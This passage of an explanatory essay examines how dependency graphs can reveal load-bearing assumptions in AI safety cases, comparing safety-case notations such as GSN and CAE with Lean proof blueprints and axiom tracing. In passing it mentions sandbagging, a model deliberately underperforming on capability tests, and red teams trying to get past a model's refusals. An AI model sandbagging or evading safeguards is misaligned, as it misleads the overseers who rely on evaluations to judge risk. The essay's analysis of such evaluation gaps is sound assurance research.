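# Can dependency graphs expose unsupported assumptions in AI safety cases?

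## What are a safety case, a dependency graph and a load-bearing assumption?

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, for why people can use a system for a particular purpose and in a particular setting with acceptably low risk. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms write safety cases for regulators. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other industries followed after disasters of their own, such as the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Operators had previously complied with detailed rules, but under the new approach they had to argue that their system met a safety goal set by the regulator. An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any important property, such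 as security.

AI developers began adopting safety cases in about 2024. They already tested what each new model could do and released it if the scores looked harmless, but they left much of the reasoning from scores to release unwritten. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out that reasoning for one kind of harm, cyberattacks, partly so that people who disagree can find the exact point of disagreement. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety policies (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, but treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The *International AI Safety Report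 2025* described adoption as limited and the method's fit for general-purpose AI as contested. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers mostly argue for safety once a model exists, whereas older industries build the case from the start of design.

### The parts of an argument

A claim is a statement that the author wants the reader to accept. The top claim is the one that the whole case supports, and it is usually too broad to test, so authors break it into narrower claims until they reach ones that evidence can directly support or undermine. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, a broad claim is that an AI system cannot make cyberattackers more capable, and a narrow one is that the system scored no higher than an apprentice-level human on a set of tasks about finding security flaws. Evidence can be a test result, an expert's opinion, a development log or a mathematical proof.

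A premise is a statement that a step of the argument uses to support its conclusion. The conclusion of one step can be a premise of the step above it. The warrant, a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, is the reason why the premises support the conclusion. Toulmin's model of argument from the 1950s underlies all the notations that safety engineers use, according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025). For example, the step from "the model failed a set of hacking puzzles" to "the model cannot find flaws in real software" relies on the warrant that the puzzles resemble real work closely enough for failure at one to predict failure at the other. Backing, also Toulmin's term, is whatever shows that a warrant holds, such as an experiment in which human hackers' puzzle scores tracked their performance on real software.

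A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or a step. For the puzzle step, Goemans and colleagues give the example that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks the model happens to do badly on. Authors write defeaters into a case so that reviewers can see how it might fail and what the developer has done about it.

Most safety arguments are inductive, as Hawkins points out. Their premises make the conclusion likely but do not prove it, so "support" here means good reason to believe a claim.

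### Dependency graphs

A dependency graph links each claim to the claims and evidence it rests on. It is usually a directed acyclic graph, which consists of points, or nodes, connected by arrows. "Directed" means that each arrow shows which node rests on the other. "Acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting node, which rules out circular support. For example, an author might argue that the monitoring software is reliable because the model behaves honestly, and that the model behaves honestly because the monitoring software has found no lies. This is circular because each claim relies on the other and nothing else supports either.

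Safety engineers already diagram their arguments in notations such as Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). Unlike an ordinary outline, a graph can have several arrows ending at one node. An outline lists each item in only one place, so an author who needs the same assumption in two places must write it twice or omit it from one of them.

### An example: releasing model M

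Suppose a developer wants to release a language model, M, and argues that the release will not noticeably help novices carry out cyberattacks. The developer offers two grounds, either of which would be enough. M may lack the skill to help, or its safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests and filters on its inputs and outputs, may prevent it from helping. These grounds match the two forms of misuse safety case, "inability" and "control", in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

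As an indented list, where each item supports the one it sits under, the argument runs:

- **T.** Releasing M will not noticeably help novices carry out cyberattacks. *(Holds if S or R holds.)*
  - **S.** M lacks the skill to help. *(Needs both items below.)*
    - **E1.** Skill tests: M scored below the danger threshold on hacking tasks.
    - **A.** Testers drew out of M as much as real users will.
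  - **R.** M's safeguards refuse to help. *(Needs both items below.)*
    - **E2.** Safeguard tests: M refused when testers tried to get help with attacks.
    - **A.** Testers drew out of M as much as real users will. *(The same statement.)*

The skill branch needs A because a model's score depends on how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities. Better prompts, a web browser, software that lets the model act in many steps, or further training on suitable examples can raise performance dramatically. A tester who only typed plain questions would therefore report a low score for a model that a hobbyist could make much stronger. Goemans and colleagues call this error underelicitation and include a claim that the evaluators avoided it.

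The safeguard branch needs A for a similar reason. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) measure safeguards with a red team, people the developer pays to try to get past them. One claim in their argument is that red-team members are, on average, more competent than individual novices, and have competitive resources and good incentives. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. If the red team were weaker than that, M's refusals in testing would be weak evidence that it would refuse after release.

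Eliciting a model's capabilities and bypassing its refusals are different tasks, so a careful author might write a separate assumption for each. The example combines them because both rely on the premise that a small group of testers, in limited time, got as far with M as the public will.

Real developers tend to argue one branch at a time. Clymer and colleagues start from a model that tests have already shown to have dangerous skills, so they cannot use the skill branch. Nor can the developers of some of the strongest models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported in September 2026 that the company's Astra model, if suitably equipped, can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. M is best pictured as a weaker model near the danger threshold, whose developer trusts the low scores but wants a second line of defence.

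In a written report, the developer of M might put the argument like this:

> M scored below our threshold on every hacking test. Our testers had good tools and several weeks with the model, and we expect they got as much skill out of it as real users will. Even if a user got more, the safeguards would get in the way, since M refused when our red team asked for help with attacks.

The paragraph states assumption A only once, in the middle of the second sentence, where it seems to apply only to the hacking tests. The words "even if" then present the safeguards as a fallback in case A is false. But if A is false, the refusal results are weaker too, since users who are better than the testers at drawing out M's skills may also be better at getting past its refusals. A reader who takes the paragraph at face value would count two independent defences. A graph would show that both depend on A, which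 would be a single node with two arrows ending at it.

### The deletion test

An assumption is load-bearing if the top claim loses its support without it. The test is to strike the assumption out, leave the rest of the argument as it was, and see whether the top claim still has support. Evidence can go through the same test:

| Struck out | Skill branch | Safeguard branch | Top claim |
|---|---|---|---|
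| E1, the skill tests | falls | stands | still has support |
| E2, the safeguard tests | stands | falls | still has support |
| E1 and E2 together | falls | falls | has no support |
| A, the assumption about testers | falls | falls | has no support |

Assumption A is load-bearing because both branches depend on it. Neither set of test results is load-bearing by itself, because the other branch can still support the top claim, T. The support for T has the form "(E1 and A) or (E2 and A)", which is equivalent to "A and (E1 or E2)". The argument therefore needs A and at least one of the two sets of test results, although the layout of the prose suggests two separate arguments.

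The term "load-bearing assumption" comes from military planning. RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when planners could no longer work from a single most likely future. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, called an assumption "important" if its being false would significantly change an organisation's plans. James Dewar changed the word to "load-bearing" in his 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*. The term has since reached AI safety. Early in its review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that Anthropic's models might commit sabotage, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming certain assumptions that METR expected to be load-bearing.

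RAND's test differs slightly from the deletion test. Dewar and colleagues suppose that the assumption is false and ask what would change, whereas the deletion test supposes only that nobody is entitled to rely on it. If a reviewer strikes out A, the developer loses the grounds for saying that M lacks the skill to help anyone, though that may well still be true. A lack of support for A is therefore a gap in the argument, which may or may not correspond to a real hazard.

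Dewar also separates load-bearing assumptions from vulnerable ones, which future events could overturn. A plan to have dinner with someone depends on that person being free. That assumption is load-bearing whether the dinner is for a first date or a spouse's birthday, but it is vulnerable for the date and fairly solid for the birthday. Calling an assumption load-bearing is therefore not a criticism, since every argument worth making has some. Assumption A is vulnerable as well as load-bearing. Clymer and colleagues expect the pool of people attacking a model's safeguards to grow after release, and in their example the developer keeps the red team working and, if necessary, restricts access before the estimated risk crosses the threshold.

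### Four ways an assumption can stand in a case

Whether a graph can "expose" an unsupported assumption depends on how much of the assumption the author has written down.

The author may have declared the assumption and supported it. The developer of M would then state A and give reasons for it, such as records of the testers' methods and an independent review of their transcripts. Goemans and colleagues treat underelicitation this way. They divide it into lack of effort by the evaluators and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms, and they list evidence against each. Exposing such an assumption means leading the reader from the top claim down to the support for the assumption, so that the reader can judge whether that support is strong enough.

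Some assumptions are stated openly but given no support. In their safety case template, Goemans and colleagues claim that lack of effort and sandbagging are the only key sources of underelicitation, and they say that they leave this as an assumption without evidence. Given a dependency graph, a program can find such assumptions by listing every claim that has nothing under it. Someone still has to review the list, because some unsupported claims are harmless. For example, the same template assumes that "conventional" and "novel" cyberattacks together cover all cyberattacks, but this follows from how they define a novel attack, as one unlike any known attack.

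A missing premise is a statement that a step needs but does not include. If the developer of M went straight from "M failed the tests" to "M lacks the skill", A would be missing, and a program that searched the graph for bare claims would find nothing wrong. Someone has to ask what else must be true for the step to work. A graph can help only by showing the step's premises together, which makes that question easier to ask.

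Feakins and colleagues found a gap of this kind in the Goemans template, where the claim that a system poses no unacceptable risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The evidence consists of monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline. These establish the claim only if the developer can stop a new kind of attack before it does serious harm. The template does not state that condition as a claim. Instead, it lists as a defeater the possibility that harm could occur faster than monitoring can catch it, which Goemans and colleagues leave for a fuller case to answer. Sometimes an author knows that premises are missing but does not name them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework half marks for its account of its assumptions, because the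 developer acknowledged that safety cases require many assumptions but did not specify them.

Dewar's experience suggests that writing down the known assumptions helps people find the unwritten ones. He recommends giving outsiders a list with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which invites them to add something that seems too obvious to mention. He reports that the method typically turns up at least one or two hidden assumptions that matter, though he is judging his own method from experience, without a comparison group.

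An omission is a hazard, use or condition that no step in the argument refers to. Suppose the developer of M considered attacks on software but not fraudulent emails, which M writes very well. Every step about software could be sound, with no premise missing, and the top claim would still be wrong. The best-known real case concerns the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. After the Royal Air Force lost one over Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers", as Hawkins recounts.

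An omission is arguably a special kind of missing premise, namely "we have considered every hazard". Goemans and colleagues write premises of this sort into their template, next to each step that divides a risk into parts. These premises give a reviewer something definite to challenge. But to identify the missing hazard as email fraud, the reviewer needs knowledge of cyberattacks that studying the argument won't supply.

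## How do dependency graphs in mathematics show what a theorem rests on?

Mathematicians also leave assumptions unwritten. They skip steps they find obvious and cite earlier results that few readers will check. But a mathematical proof is deductive, so its premises guarantee its conclusion, and software can test whether the stated premises are enough.

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. Formalising a theorem means rewriting its statement and proof in that language. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of the proof assistant Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Mathematicians took it up, and by June 2026 more than 750 contributors had formalised over 270,000 theorems, by the project's own figures (Lean, 2026). Formalising a long proof can take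 a team years, and the team needs to know what each part rests on and which parts are still missing.

### Drawing a blueprint

Many teams plan the work with a blueprint, a human-readable outline of the proof with a dependency graph. The mathematician Patrick Massot created the usual tool, leanblueprint, in 2020 for a project on turning a sphere inside out. Its documentation, PyPI's *Lean blueprints*, describes a few commands that an author adds to an ordinary mathematical document.

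The author first gives every definition, theorem and lemma (a minor result that serves as a step towards a theorem) a label. The command `\uses` lists the labels of whatever a statement or proof relies on. The command `\lean` gives the name of the matching piece of Lean code, and `\leanok` claims that the formal version is finished. For a theorem about prime numbers, the source might look like this:

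```
\begin{theorem}\label{T2}
  \lean{infinite_primes_three_mod_four}
  \leanok
  Infinitely many primes leave remainder 3
  when divided by 4.
\end{theorem}
\begin{proof}
  \leanok
  \uses{L1, L2}
  ...
\end{proof}
```

The statement and the proof have separate commands because stating a result may require different things from proving it. The tool draws the graph from the `\uses` commands and works out the colours from the `\leanok` commands. A node's border shows the state of its statement, and its fill shows the state of its proof. A blue fill means that the proof is ready to formalise, and a light green fill means that it has been formalised. In January 2024, Massot added a darker green for nodes that have been formalised along with everything they depend on (Massot 2024, *blueprint changes*).

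Suppose that a small blueprint contains theorem T2 and four other results, and that nobody has yet formalised the proof of L2:

| Node | Statement | Proof uses | Formal proof | Fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Every whole number above 1 is a prime or a product of primes | – | finished | dark green |
| L2 | If several numbers each leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, so does their product | – | missing | blue |
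| T1 | There are infinitely many primes | L1 | finished | dark green |
| T2 | Infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 | L1, L2 | finished | light green |
| C | Above any number, some two primes differ by a multiple of 4 | T2 | finished | light green |

The proof of T2 starts by supposing that only finitely many primes leave remainder 3. Multiplying them all together, multiplying the result by 4 and subtracting 1 gives a number that also leaves remainder 3. By L1, this number is a prime or a product of primes, all of them odd. They cannot all leave remainder 1, because by L2 their product would then leave remainder 1. So at least one of them leaves remainder 3 and is among the primes multiplied at the start. That prime would then divide both the new number and the number one higher, which no prime can do.

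Lean has accepted this argument, but it has verified only that T2 follows if L2 holds. C also depends on L2, even though L2 does not appear in the proof of C. T1 does not depend on L2. The two shades of green mark this difference.

The graph shows what these particular proofs rest on, which may be more than the theorems need. For example, any three odd primes above a given number each leave remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4, so two of them must share a remainder and differ by a multiple of 4. An author who proved C this way, from T1, could delete L2 without losing C.

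Light green nodes are common in practice. When Han (2023), in *CFP*, asked Lean users how to improve blueprints, Yaël Dillies explained that nodes often turn green before their prerequisites, for example when a prerequisite turns out to be harder than expected. The colours can also hide which results a project plans to assume rather than prove. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024. In an April 2026 talk, *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) pointed out two blue nodes that looked the same on the project's graph. The team had to prove one, a theorem of Andrew Wiles, but planned to assume the other, which Barry Mazur proved in the 1970s.

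### Links that people write

Massot's tool checks only that each Lean name in the blueprint exists and cannot verify that a `\uses` command is correct. Several people in Han's discussion wanted software to generate the links, but Massot called the lack of automatic links a "very important feature". Software could take the links from cross-references that authors already write, such as "by Lemma 3", but Massot objected that these would miss many dependencies. Johan Commelin, another Lean user, gave the main reason, which is that proofs depend on definitions that authors almost never cross-reference.

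Cross-references can also suggest dependencies that do not exist. Commelin's example was a remark that a later proposition will prove a similar result in another setting. The remark mentions the proposition but does not rely on it.

*proofgraph* (Senellart, 2026) describes a newer package that links one result to another whenever the proof of the first contains a cross-reference to the second. This is convenient because an ordinary paper needs no extra commands, but links can be misleading or missing. If somebody notices the problem, authors can suppress a misleading reference or add a `\uses` command where the proof relies on something it does not cite.

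Handwritten links also have gaps, some deliberate. The mathematician Terence Tao said in the same discussion that he had removed links to basic definitions, such as entropy, because they cluttered the graph. Another participant observed that many proofs in blueprints are empty because the author found them too obvious to write out or went straight to the Lean code. A handwritten graph therefore shows the dependencies its author thought worth recording.

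### What Lean will not accept

Authors have no such discretion in Lean. Lean turns each proof into a single expression in which every step names the rule, definition or earlier result that justifies it. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, then checks the expression. It accepts a name only if that name refers to a hypothesis stated in the theorem being proved, or to an existing definition, theorem or axiom (a statement Lean accepts without proof).

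If the proof of T2 left out L2, Lean would report an unproved step where the product of the primes has to leave remainder 1. The mathematician could then prove the step directly, cite a lemma or explicitly assume it. This check catches any missing premise, whereas a link in a safety case records only someone's judgement that one statement supports another.

Lean lets an author postpone a proof by typing `sorry` in its place. Lean then treats the statement as proved, but records that it depends on a special axiom called `sorryAx`. The command `#print axioms` traces everything a theorem's proof uses, directly or indirectly, and lists the axioms it depends on. For T1 it would list at most Lean's three standard axioms: the axiom of choice, one that treats statements that imply each other as equal, and one that governs the grouping of objects that count as equivalent. For T2 and C the list would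 also contain `sorryAx`.

The list does not show which lemma contains the `sorry`, so an author still needs the graph to find it. If the author had declared L2 as an axiom instead, L2 would appear in the list by name. But an assumption written into the theorem's own statement never appears there. For example, the author could rewrite T2 to read "if L2 holds, then infinitely many primes leave remainder 3". Lean would accept this with no unusual axioms, and only someone who read the statement would find the assumption.

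These checks work on very large proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* presented a complete Lean proof of the theorem, written in 11 days by dozens of agents running its Claude model. At 13 million lines, the proof is too long for a person to read for hidden assumptions, but the list of axioms it relies on fits on one line and contains only the three standard ones. The proof therefore includes a proof of the part of Mazur's theorem that Buzzard's team had planned to assume. A companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, counts 29,511 theorems in the final dependency tree. The agents also proved about 800 theorems that the finished proof does not use.

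The list is only as trustworthy as the software that prints it. The security company Trail of Bits found a bug that made two of Lean's ways of running code disagree about whether a piece of text was empty, as its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes. That produced a contradiction, from which one can prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and closed the remaining gap five days later. They note that running a proof through several kernels written by different people can help, since a disagreement between kernels can expose a bug that none would catch alone. Anthropic used two outside checkers. Buzzard also compiled the Fermat proof and had an AI agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, as The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude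 did it* reports. The agent flagged about 100 lines, which turned out to define a harmless shortcut.

### Links taken from checked code

Lean records what each proof uses, so software can draw the dependency graph from that record. *LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this. The user tags a theorem in the Lean code as a blueprint node. The tool then follows every name in the theorem's statement and proof, and the names those depend on, until it reaches other tagged results or axioms. It works like `#print axioms`, except that it stops at tagged results.

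Where the author puts the tags affects where the gap appears in the graph. If L2 has a tag, the search from T2 stops there, and the tool marks the proof of T2 as finished and L2 as unfinished. If L2 has no tag, the search continues through it to the `sorry`, and the tool marks T2 itself as unfinished.

Zhu and colleagues converted five existing projects, including Buzzard's, and compared the extracted links with the ones people had written. In a project on Carleson's theorem, about the convergence of Fourier series, the old graph included a result that no proof used, because a related result had been used instead. In a project on Brownian motion, a missing link made a lemma look unused when another proof depended on it. Other blueprints listed theorems without noting that Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained them. One project had marked dependencies for its statements but not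 for its proofs. Zhu and colleagues report these as examples and give no totals, so we know that expert teams make such mistakes but not how often.

Missing links are the more worrying kind of error for anyone looking for the assumptions a result depends on, because they make the deletion test give the wrong answer. A reader of the old Brownian motion graph, for example, could have concluded that the lemma was safe to delete.

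Dependencies can be extracted only once the code exists. Until then the links in a plan are guesses, as the Fermat agents found. They chose what to work on from a shared graph of theorem statements, each with an estimate of its difficulty. On the fourth day one agent checked a lemma that another had rated at a few days' work. When it worked through the idea for the proof, it found that the proof needed a theorem of Kenneth Ribet, which the project had rated at months of work. Nothing in the lemma's label indicated this dependency.

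A complete record also looks very different from the graph a mathematician draws. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, extracted every dependency in a February 2026 copy of the library. They counted 308,129 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) and 8.4 million links, about 27 per declaration. Lean inserts 74.2% of these links, which do not appear in the source code that people write. When someone types a + 0 = a, for example, Lean looks up what "+" and "0" mean for that kind of number, and each lookup adds a link. For one small set of lemmas about lists, the blueprint had four nodes and Lean's record had seven.

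Much of the extra detail doesn't interest mathematicians. The second most cited item in the library, with 69,580 citations, is the rule that everything equals itself. The Chinese Remainder Theorem, a staple of number theory courses, is not in the top 100. Li and colleagues conclude that a high link count indicates technical usefulness more than mathematical depth. Tags in LeanArchitect are a compromise in which people choose which nodes appear in the drawing and the software works out how they connect.

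### A faulty lemma under accepted work

Buzzard's project has also shown that a published theory can rest on a proof with a mistake. The mistake concerned divided powers, which are a substitute for xⁿ/n!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Many number systems that number theorists use don't allow division by n!. *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (2025) traces the interest in divided powers to a difficulty with calculus. Integrating a polynomial introduces fractions, so Alexander Grothendieck suggested working in a system where xⁿ/n! always makes sense.

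Norbert Roby published a general construction of such a system in 1965. Pierre Berthelot later built crystalline cohomology, a technique for studying equations in arithmetic modulo a prime, on a related object whose definition starts from Roby's. Wiles and his collaborators used crystalline cohomology and its successors, among other tools, for Fermat's Last Theorem, according to *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra* (Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández, 2025).

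While translating this material for Lean, Antoine Chambert-Loir found an error in Roby's proof. In Lemma 8, Roby had misquoted an earlier result about how the construction changes with the underlying number system. Mathematicians had relied on the theory for decades without noticing the error. Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández explain that specialists mostly treat these objects as black boxes. The full details take more than 100 pages, compared with 15 for the usual summary.

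In the abstract of a Cambridge talk, *Formalizing Fermat*, Buzzard (2025) describes finding holes in old mathematics as an unexpected consequence of the project. The two mathematicians' paper on divided powers confirms that the original construction contained a mistake. It also shows that the damage was limited, because Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had already sketched another proof that avoids the faulty step. The theorem was therefore true, and crystalline cohomology remained sound. According to a news summary quoted by Wheeler (2024), in *Article "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof"*, the repair was quick.

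A dependency graph alone could not have found this error, though it might have persuaded someone to check Roby's theorem first by showing how much rested on it. The error came to light because someone had to write out the proof in full. The repair then went through the same process. In December 2025 the Lean version by Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández still took one proposition as an explicit axiom, so the construction remained conditional on it. Fermat's Last Theorem no longer depends on anyone's confidence in Roby, because Anthropic's proof would have failed at any step that used a false lemma.

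### Checking the right theorem

Lean checks the statement that someone typed, which may not be the one they meant to prove. In Han's discussion, Tao gave this as a reason to have people mark statements as finished by hand. Definitions carry the same risk. Buzzard asked an AI system to define Hilbert modular forms, which the Fermat project needs, and got a wrong definition, then a less wrong one, then one that was nearly right.

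Some wrong statements are noticed because nobody can prove them. When Zhu and colleagues had AI systems formalise a version of Taylor's theorem, the systems could not prove the last three lemmas. They had used the ordinary derivative for a function that was only known to have a derivative within an interval, which made some of the lemmas false. A wrong statement that can be proved is worse. Tao came across one in a formalisation of a problem posed by Paul Erdős. An AI system had produced a proof that Lean accepted, but the graph from LeanArchitect showed that the proof used none of the surrounding lemmas, which were meant to make it possible. The formal statement turned out to differ from the intended one. The graph helped by accurately showing that links were absent, but it took someone who knew what the proof should need to notice that this was odd.

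Comparing the statement with an independent version is a more direct safeguard. Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the one already in Mathlib. A new theorem often has no reference copy, and then people have to read the statement closely.

Two results from 2026 on the Navier–Stokes equations show how much can turn on one term. The equations describe how a fluid moves:

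∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force, such as stirring. A famous question is whether a flow that starts smooth can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can under a smooth outside force, as Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up with no outside force. That month Terence Tao discussed their proof, which also has a computer-checkable version, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*.

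Leaving aside technical conditions, the September theorem is that some smooth starting flow and some smooth force f together lead to blow-up. The November theorem is that some smooth starting flow leads to blow-up when f is zero. The second implies the first, because zero counts as a smooth force. The first does not imply the second, because the blow-up might depend on the force. Both theorems answer a legitimate question, and Charles Fefferman's official description of the million-dollar prize problem accepts blow-up with a smooth force. But the question of whether a fluid can blow up without an external force had no answer until November.

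Lean can accept either theorem, and a reader couldn't tell from the axiom list or the colours which one it had checked. If a blueprint's text read "solutions can blow up" and left out the force, the `\lean` command would still point to a real theorem with a complete proof, and every node would be dark green.

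## How do AI safety cases lay out their premises, and what does a link mean?

Safety case writers use ordinary language, and no software rejects their arguments for lacking a premise, as Lean does with proofs. They can instead use notations that give claims, evidence and assumptions separate places in a diagram. The two main notations, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), both draw on Toulmin's model.

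### Toulmin's model

Toulmin wanted to describe reasoning that makes a conclusion likely without proving it. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) repeats one of Toulmin's examples. Hardly any Swedes are Roman Catholics, and Peterson is a Swede, so Peterson is almost certainly not a Roman Catholic. Both premises could be true and the conclusion still false.

The model has six parts. In one example, the claim is that Peterson is not a Roman Catholic, the grounds are that he is a Swede, and the warrant is that almost no Swedes are Catholics. The backing for the warrant might be census figures. The qualifier, "almost certainly", gives the strength of the claim. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the step from grounds to claim fails, such as Peterson having trained as a Catholic priest.

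Safety engineers kept the claim, the grounds and the warrant, but Rushby notes that they seem not to use the qualifier. He thinks a case should mark any step that is less than certain. Without such marks, the arrows for near-certain and weak steps look the same.

### Goals, solutions and assumptions in GSN

Researchers at the University of York developed GSN in the early 1990s. The current rules are in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which a working group of the British Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains. GSN has six core elements, which could appear in the argument for releasing model M as follows:

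| Element | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | M lacks the skill to help novices carry out cyberattacks |
| Strategy | How lower goals support a higher one | Argue over each kind of cyberattack |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | Report of the skill tests |
| Context | Background or a definition | Novice: someone with little or no relevant experience |
| Assumption | A statement offered without support | Testers drew out of M as much as real users will |
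| Justification | A reason for choosing a goal or strategy | Company policy sets this danger threshold |

Two kinds of arrow join the elements of a GSN diagram. A "SupportedBy" arrow runs from a goal or strategy to whatever supports it, and an "InContextOf" arrow runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. The arrows cannot form loops, and one element can sit under several others, so a GSN diagram is a dependency graph in the sense used here.

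SCSC reads the SupportedBy arrows under a goal as one joint assertion that the lower goals, if all true, are enough to establish the higher one. If a goal has two strategies under it, the argument needs both. Core GSN therefore has no symbol for "either of these would do", which is how the developer of M argues. The developer would have to put the "or" into the wording of a strategy. A program that read only the arrows would treat both branches as necessary and report that the top claim depends on each set of test results, although it needs only one.

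SCSC defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". No SupportedBy arrow may start from one, so an author who wants to give reasons for an assumption has to redraw it as a goal. In the standard's example, the author argues that every hazard has been eliminated and attaches the assumption "All credible hazards have been identified" to that strategy. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft failed on this assumption. GSN makes the assumption easy to find but does not require the author to support it.

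GSN has a separate mark, a hollow diamond, for a goal whose supporting argument the author has not developed. A program could list these goals and the assumptions together, but a reviewer should treat them differently. The author still has to supply an argument for a goal marked with a diamond, whereas a finished case can include assumptions without supporting arguments.

An assumption also applies to everything below the element it is attached to, and the author need not repeat it there. If the developer of M attached the assumption about testers to the top goal, both branches would rely on it, even though no arrow would run from either branch to the assumption. Anyone tracing what a claim relies on therefore has to check the elements above it as well as those below.

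### What a context node asserts

Context nodes cause more trouble, because engineers disagree about whether they assert anything. Patrick Graydon's *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (2014) discusses an example from the GSN standard, in which the goal states that a control system is acceptably safe to operate and an attached context node reads "Control System Definition". Readers might think that the node claims the system in operation matches the definition, that it only identifies the system under discussion, or that it names a document worth consulting. A false claim would undermine the goal, but a pointer to a document is neither true nor false, so it gives a reviewer nothing to check.

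The published guidance conflicted. The first edition of the standard advised against using context nodes for information that supports a claim. But a 2011 method that Graydon co-wrote treated each context node as a claim that the document it named was the right one and fit for its purpose. The method's main example is an argument that an insulin pump is safe. It has goals for five hazards, such as infection and electric shock, and a context node that reads "List of credible hazards". No goal states that the list is complete, so the argument works only if the context node counts as a claim that it is.

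Graydon describes a hypothetical case in which two people divide up a review. The first reaches the node for the hazard list, takes it as the explanation of a term, and moves on. The second reviews the goals underneath, takes the same node as a claim that the list is complete, and assumes that the first has checked it. Because neither has checked that claim, the system may enter service with a serious hazard that nobody addressed. Competent reviewers could make this mistake if they had learned the notation from different documents, though Graydon cites no accident that happened this way.

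His remedy is to use context nodes only for definitions. In his version of the pump argument, the node reads "Identified credible hazards: the hazards listed in the hazard log", and he adds a new goal, that the log contains all credible hazards, which needs support like any other. Engineers have only partly adopted the idea. In his 2025 paper, Hawkins words the context nodes of a similar pump example as definitions, but his key to the notation still describes context as a statement of "information or assumptions".

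### Reasons for the step itself

A GSN author can use a strategy or a justification to explain why a step in the argument holds, but both are optional. In an example that Rushby takes from the GSN standard, the top goal links directly to two lower goals with no explanation. He warns that different readers may then supply different reasons for the same link.

Hawkins recommends limiting the main diagram, which he calls the risk argument, to claims with a direct role in the chain of causes leading to a hazard. Reasons for trusting the evidence and the steps go into separate confidence arguments. A small marker on an arrow, called an assurance claim point, shows that a confidence argument exists. This separation is meant to keep material included "just in case" from obscuring the main argument.

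Separating confidence arguments from the main argument makes the main diagram easier to read, but it could hide an assumption the safety case depends on from anyone who looks only at that diagram. The claim that M's testers did as well as real users will concerns the quality of the tests, so it would probably go into a confidence argument, or into two, one for each set of tests. The main diagram would then show two independent branches. Rushby objects to the separation for a different reason. He argues that if a confidence claim removes a real doubt about a step, it is one of the step's premises and belongs with the others. He suspects that a confidence claim that removes no real doubt serves no purpose, and he knows of no method for deciding when an author has supplied enough such claims.

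CAE, which the London company Adelard developed, puts more emphasis on explaining each step. An argument node sits between a claim and whatever supports it, and can hold a long written justification. Adelard has also catalogued common kinds of step, called blocks, and the conditions under which each one works, called side-warrants.

The most common kind of step divides a system into parts, and Rushby shows why it needs a side-warrant. Suppose that a system must respond within 10 milliseconds and that its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. The total is 9, so the claim follows if the connections between them add no more than 1. But showing that an aeroplane's wheels, rudder and wings are each safe doesn't show that the aeroplane is safe, because safety also depends on how the parts work together. The two arguments would look alike in a diagram, and without the side-warrant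 a reader couldn't tell that only the first one works.

### What Assurance 2.0 adds

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets stricter rules for this practice. It distinguishes between reasoning steps, which support a claim with other claims, and evidential steps, which support a claim with evidence.

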